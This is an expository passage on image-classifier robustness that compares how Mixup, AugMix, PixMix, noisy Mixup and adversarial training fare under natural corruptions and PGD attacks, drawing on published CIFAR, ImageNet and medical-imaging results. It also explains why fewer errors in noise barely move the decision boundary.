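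### The same networks under both tests

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, trained a wide 40-layer network with each of several methods and tested it under both natural shift and worst-case attack. For natural shift, they used standard corrupted copies of the CIFAR test sets, with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. For the attack, they used 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2, a quarter of the usual size.

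AutoAugment searches for the combination of simple image operations that gives the best validation accuracy. AugMix blends several altered versions of one picture. PixMix blends a picture with fractals and with patterns that strongly activate a network's neurons. AugMix and PixMix leave the label unchanged. The table converts the published errors to accuracies.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 corrupted | CIFAR-100 PGD |
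|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 73.6% | 8.7% | 50.0% | 3.2% |
| Mixup | 95.8% | 79.0% | 6.7% | 52.0% | 2.6% |
| CutMix | 96.0% | 73.5% | 7.9% | 48.5% | 3.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.1% | 77.8% | 4.9% | 53.0% | 1.9% |
| AugMix | 95.7% | 87.6% | 13.2% | 64.6% | 4.4% |
| PixMix | 95.8% | 90.5% | 17.9% | 69.5% | 7.1% |

On CIFAR-10, Mixup gained 5.4 points on corrupted images and lost 2.0 under attack, while AutoAugment gained 4.2 points on corrupted images and lost 3.8 under attack. CutMix gained nothing on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and lost 1.5 points on CIFAR-100, so mixing two images does not always help, even with natural shift.

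AugMix and PixMix improved on both tests, but by very different amounts. PixMix removed 64% of the standard network's errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and only 10% of its errors under PGD. It still misclassified four in five attacked pictures, although the attacker could change each pixel value by no more than 2. (AugMix might have done better with its full training loss. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the part that penalises inconsistent predictions, because it needs at least three times the memory.)

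The contrast was sharper on ImageNet. On ten artificial corruptions, such as checkerboards and sparkles, error fell from 61.0% with standard training to 55.0% with Mixup and 44.3% with PixMix. PGD at the same budget of 2 reduced every method's accuracy to zero.

The "Adversaries" errors that Islam and colleagues reported for Mixup, CutMix and PixMix match those of Hendrycks and colleagues on CIFAR-100, so Islam and colleagues presumably used the same attack, 20-step PGD at a budget of 2. If so, they measured the 89.2% error of S²-FracMix at only a quarter of the usual budget.

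In a separate test on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Islam and colleagues measured 46.7% accuracy for CutMix, 50.6% for FMix, 51.4% for AdAutoMix and 53.8% for S²-FracMix. The six methods in the comparison ranked in the same order as they did under FGSM, except that FMix beat CutMix by almost four points on corrupted images and the two were level under FGSM. A one-step attack such as FGSM can therefore make progress on natural shift look like progress against an adversary.

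Verma and colleagues tested another kind of shift by training 34-layer networks on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures and then rotating, shearing or rescaling the test pictures. The first row gives the accuracy of the same architecture on unaltered pictures.

| Test pictures | No mixing | Mixup, α = 1 | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.5% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Rotated by up to 20° | 52.96% | 55.55% | 60.08% |
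| Rotated by up to 40° | 33.82% | 37.73% | 42.13% |
| Sheared by up to 28.6° | 55.92% | 58.16% | 62.85% |
| Zoomed in, 80% rescale | 47.95% | 52.18% | 52.70% |
| Zoomed in, 60% rescale | 12.68% | 13.75% | 11.49% |
| Zoomed out, 120% rescale | 43.18% | 60.02% | 63.59% |
| Zoomed out, 140% rescale | 19.34% | 41.81% | 45.29% |

Some of these gains reflect only better general accuracy. Under rotation of up to 20°, Mixup gained 2.6 points, less than the 3.0 it gained on unaltered pictures, so rotation hurt the Mixup network at least as much as the ordinary one. Manifold Mixup gained 7.1 points under the same rotation and 5.2 on unaltered pictures. The gains of 17 to 26 points on zoomed-out pictures are far too large to come from better general accuracy alone. Under the strongest zoom-in, Manifold Mixup did slightly worse than no mixing.

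Verma and colleagues ran their attacks on other networks, so their shift and attack results are less directly comparable than those of Hendrycks and colleagues. On those networks, Manifold Mixup had a large advantage under FGSM but no significant advantage under PGD.

### Why fewer errors in noise barely move the boundary

The two tests use different inputs. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale typically changes a pixel by about 25 brightness levels, while the usual attack can change it by at most 8. Fog and rotation can change many pixels by much more. Almost all naturally shifted images therefore lie outside the ε-ball, so accuracy on them does not show whether the model misclassifies any image inside it.

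For noise, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an exact relation in the simplest case. Suppose the boundary near a correctly classified picture is a flat surface at ℓ2 distance d. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The noisy copy is misclassified when this part exceeds d. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, then

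μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The table applies the formula at σ = 0.1.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.128 |
| 1% | 0.233 |
| 0.5% | 0.258 |
| 0.1% | 0.309 |
| One in a million | 0.475 |

Halving the error from 1% to 0.5% would be a clear success on a noise benchmark, but it moves the boundary only 0.025, or 11%, farther away. For the boundary to lie beyond the common CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 0.5, the network would have to misclassify at most about three in ten million noisy copies.

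For a fixed σ, random noise gets longer as the number of dimensions grows. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, which is 24 times the distance to the boundary at 1% error. The noise is spread over all 3,072 directions, so on average very little of it points at the boundary, while an attacker puts the whole perturbation in that one direction.

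A similar calculation covers ℓ∞ attacks, which can move a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are spread like random Gaussian draws, that sum is about 44 times the weight vector's Euclidean length. A boundary 0.233 away in ℓ2 distance is then only 1.3 brightness levels away under ℓ∞, and halving the error rate in noise moves it to 1.5 levels. Both distances are within the budget of 2 levels that Hendrycks and colleagues used, so a network could halve its errors in noise and still fail their attack on the same picture.

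The formula applies to a single picture, whereas a benchmark averages error over thousands. The average error can also fall because a method helps with the pictures that noise affects most, without changing the distance for the others.

Other natural shifts are less uniform than Gaussian noise. They often follow directions in which photographs already vary, such as overall brightness, and Mixup penalises sensitivity most along these directions.

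### The case that the two are linked

Ford and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. If a linear classifier makes 1% errors in this noise, it must have an error at distance 0.233, so adversarial examples this close to ordinary pictures should not be surprising. On this view, both research communities are studying the same set of errors, with one measuring how large the set is and the other measuring how close it comes to ordinary pictures.

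Their experiments support this for real networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most pictures fell close to the line predicted by the linear formula. Training on noisy pictures and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

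They also use a theorem that holds for any classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, with μ below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

with equality when the errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary. A classifier with 1% errors at σ = 0.1 therefore has an error within 0.233 of at least half of its noisy copies, whatever its architecture or training.

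This strongly supports one direction of the link. No defence can make noisy pictures safe from attack while leaving many errors in noise. But the inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. Reducing errors in noise raises that limit without guaranteeing that the nearest error moves farther away. A network can have few errors in noise and still have one very close to every picture, because a thin sliver of errors takes up almost no volume.

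In one of their ImageNet examples, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the flat-boundary formula predicts a "poodle" error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error of another class, "indri", at 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". The rate at which noise produces one wrong class is therefore a poor guide to how close errors of other classes are.

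In randomised smoothing, the same expression gives the certified radius. The guarantee holds because the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of each picture. A network that classifies each picture once gets no such guarantee, even if it is equally accurate in noise.

Ford and colleagues recommend noise tests as a check on new defences. They tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test would therefore have exposed all of them without any attack. But a defence that passes a noise test may still fail under attack. In the ImageNet experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, Mixup lowered the error score for Gaussian noise from 78 to 69, yet the Mixup network had zero accuracy under PGD.

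Reaching high robustness through noise training alone would also be very hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. That 22.5% test error is far above the few in ten million that high robustness would require.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a quantity that links Mixup to robustness under natural shift. Take a picture x_r that the network assigns to class i, and a second point x_s that it assigns to class j. Let g be the predicted probability of class i minus that of class j. Along the line from x_r to x_s, g falls from a positive to a negative value. Boundary thickness is the average length of the stretch on which g lies between two chosen values a and b:

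thickness = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · (share of the line on which a < g < b) ]

If the line is 1 unit long and g lies between the two values on 20% of it, that pair contributes 0.2. Yang and colleagues set a = 0 and b = 0.75. For the second point, they used an adversarial example of x_r aimed at a random class. They averaged over 320 pictures.

They trained several residual, VGG and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries, ordinary training with weight decay came next, and training without weight decay gave the thinnest. Accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions followed the same order for every network. This fits the idea that thick boundaries help with natural shift, though other differences between the training methods could affect both boundary thickness and accuracy.

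They also proved that Mixup has the best possible thickness in a minimax sense. On a line between two training pictures of different classes, a perfectly trained Mixup network changes its prediction at a constant rate. So g falls evenly from 1 to −1, and every band of g values of a given width takes up the same share of the line. If g fell unevenly, it would pass through some band faster and make that band thinner. The result concerns lines of the kind Mixup trains on, whereas the measurements follow lines towards adversarial examples.

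Thickness is not the same as distance to the boundary. For a two-class linear classifier with weights w, Yang and colleagues' formula at a = 0 and b = 0.75 gives

thickness = ln 7 / ‖w‖ ≈ 1.95 / ‖w‖

provided the line is long enough to cover the whole range. Halving all the weights and the constant term doubles the thickness, but it only lowers the classifier's confidence and leaves the boundary exactly where it was. Mixup lowers confidence between classes, so it can thicken the boundary without moving it away from the data.

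This explains how Mixup can have the thickest boundaries in the comparison and almost no accuracy under PGD. In Yang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, the Mixup network for CIFAR-10 had 78.5% accuracy on corrupted pictures and 2.0% under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8. The CIFAR-100 network had 51.3% and 0.0%.

Thickness is more informative when comparing networks that all had adversarial training. Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, Cutout and the stopping time. Settings that produced thicker boundaries also gave higher robust test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. An approximate measure of the margin, the distance to the boundary, did not separate better networks from worse ones. PGD training had already pushed the boundary away from the training images, and thickness seems to track how much the networks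 overfit.

### How adversarially trained networks handle natural shift

Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues and found that adversarial training helps with about half of the corruptions. If robustness to natural shift and robustness to worst-case attack were the same property, it should help with all of them. The table gives accuracies averaged over five strengths of each corruption. The last column is for a network trained with Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to σ = 0.1.

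| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
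| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 4.6 points but did worse than standard training on seven of the 15 corruptions. It helped most with noise and glass blur and hurt most with fog and low contrast, with losses that grew with severity. At the highest severity, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% under low contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% in fog. Training on random noise produced the same pattern, so these losses are not specific to adversarial training.

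One plausible reason is that both methods teach a network to ignore small differences in brightness, and low contrast makes every difference small. Reducing the contrast of the two-pixel cat (200, 40) to a tenth gives (128, 112). Changing each pixel by 8 could then make both 120, a uniform grey. A network that has learned to ignore changes of 8 may therefore ignore most of the contrast that remains in the image.

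On ImageNet, the average moved in the opposite direction. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8 and another trained against ℓ2 attacks. Lower values are better in every column, and the last two columns are benchmark scores rather than plain error rates.

| Training | Clean error | Error on ten artificial corruptions | Standard corruption score | Score for changing predictions |
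|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 61.0% | 78.2 | 58.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 45.5% | 68.0% | 92.6 | 38.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 37.2% | 64.9% | 85.5 | 29.2 |

The ℓ∞ network classified corrupted pictures less accurately than the standard network, largely because it was less accurate in general. The artificial corruptions added 22.5 points to its error, compared with 37 for the standard network, but its error on clean pictures was almost twice as high.

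The last column measures how often the prediction changes along a sequence of slightly altered pictures, for example as snow gets heavier or the camera tilts. Adversarial training made predictions much more stable by this measure. Brightness was again an exception, with the score rising from 62 to 80 for the ℓ∞ network. The score does not measure accuracy, because a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout also counts as stable.

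A network can become more robust to attack while becoming much worse in noise. Ford and colleagues found this in a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST digits. In Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black or white, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The network appears to have learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small ℓ∞ changes but does not help with larger ones. The decision boundary is then far from linear, so the formula that linked noise and distance no longer applies.

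### Training for both

Training for one goal doesn't achieve the other, so some researchers train for both. Yang and colleagues proposed noisy Mixup, which needs no adversarial examples. With some probability, it replaces one of the two pictures in a blend with random noise, which has its own label, "none". The network learns to be less certain the more noise a picture contains. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18. The transferred attacks came from a larger network, ResNet-110.

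| Dataset and training | Clean | Corrupted | Transferred attack | PGD, ε = 4 | PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy Mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 25.7% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Mixup | 78.3% | 51.3% | 37.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy Mixup | 72.2% | 52.5% | 60.1% | 6.7% | 1.5% |

On CIFAR-10, noisy Mixup improved both kinds of robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points. Its robustness to white-box attack remained low on both datasets and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points at ε = 4 on CIFAR-10. As with plain Mixup, the better results against transferred attacks are weak evidence of robustness.

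Adding adversarial training to AugMix makes a model much more robust to attack. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of combining the two. Natural shift is an everyday problem in hospitals because scanners, settings and patients differ. The paper cites a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, fewer than 6% of which tested on external data.

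The older of the two methods, RobustAugMix, uses three versions of each picture: the original x, an AugMix version x′ and an adversarial version x + δ. It minimises

CE(f(x), y) + c · JSD(f(x), f(x′), f(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy loss and c is a constant. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average, so it is zero when all three agree. Only the clean picture is compared with the true label, so the adversarial picture affects training only through the JSD term. Earlier work had found that the method gives up some accuracy under attack.

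The newer method, called RTDA, changes one term:

CE(f(x + δ), y) + c · JSD(f(x), f(x′), f(x + δ))

Now the network must label the adversarial picture correctly, as in ordinary adversarial training, and the second term pushes it to give the same answer for the clean and altered versions.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested both methods on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. The natural shift was a change in contrast, and the attack was 20-step PGD at a range of budgets. They measured performance under the shift with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

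No method was best at everything. On X-rays, adversarial training alone was 3 to 5 points more accurate than RTDA under the stronger attacks, but it handled the change in contrast poorly. Simple training on contrast changes did best under the shift, and only RTDA did well under both the attacks and the shift. On mammograms, RTDA was the most accurate under attack up to a budget of 8 and second best under the shift. On ultrasound, RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy at the largest attack budget, while RobustAugMix fell to around 30%. But RTDA lost some clean accuracy, and RobustAugMix and AugMix did better under the shift.

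RTDA may be less robust than these tests suggest. The methods that did well under the shift had been trained on the same kind of contrast change, so the results do not show how they would handle a new scanner or an unfamiliar type of shift. The mammogram attack also seems weak, since even the standard network kept at least 50% accuracy up to a budget of 5. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suspect that high-resolution images are harder to attack, but the budget may simply have been small. If it is an ℓ2 distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 5 spread evenly over 1,024 × 1,024 pixels changes each pixel by only about 1.2 brightness levels.

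None of these paired comparisons used AutoAttack. This hardly matters for plain Mixup and CutMix, because PGD had already brought their accuracy close to zero. Noisy Mixup and RTDA kept more accuracy under PGD, so a stronger attack could still lower it.
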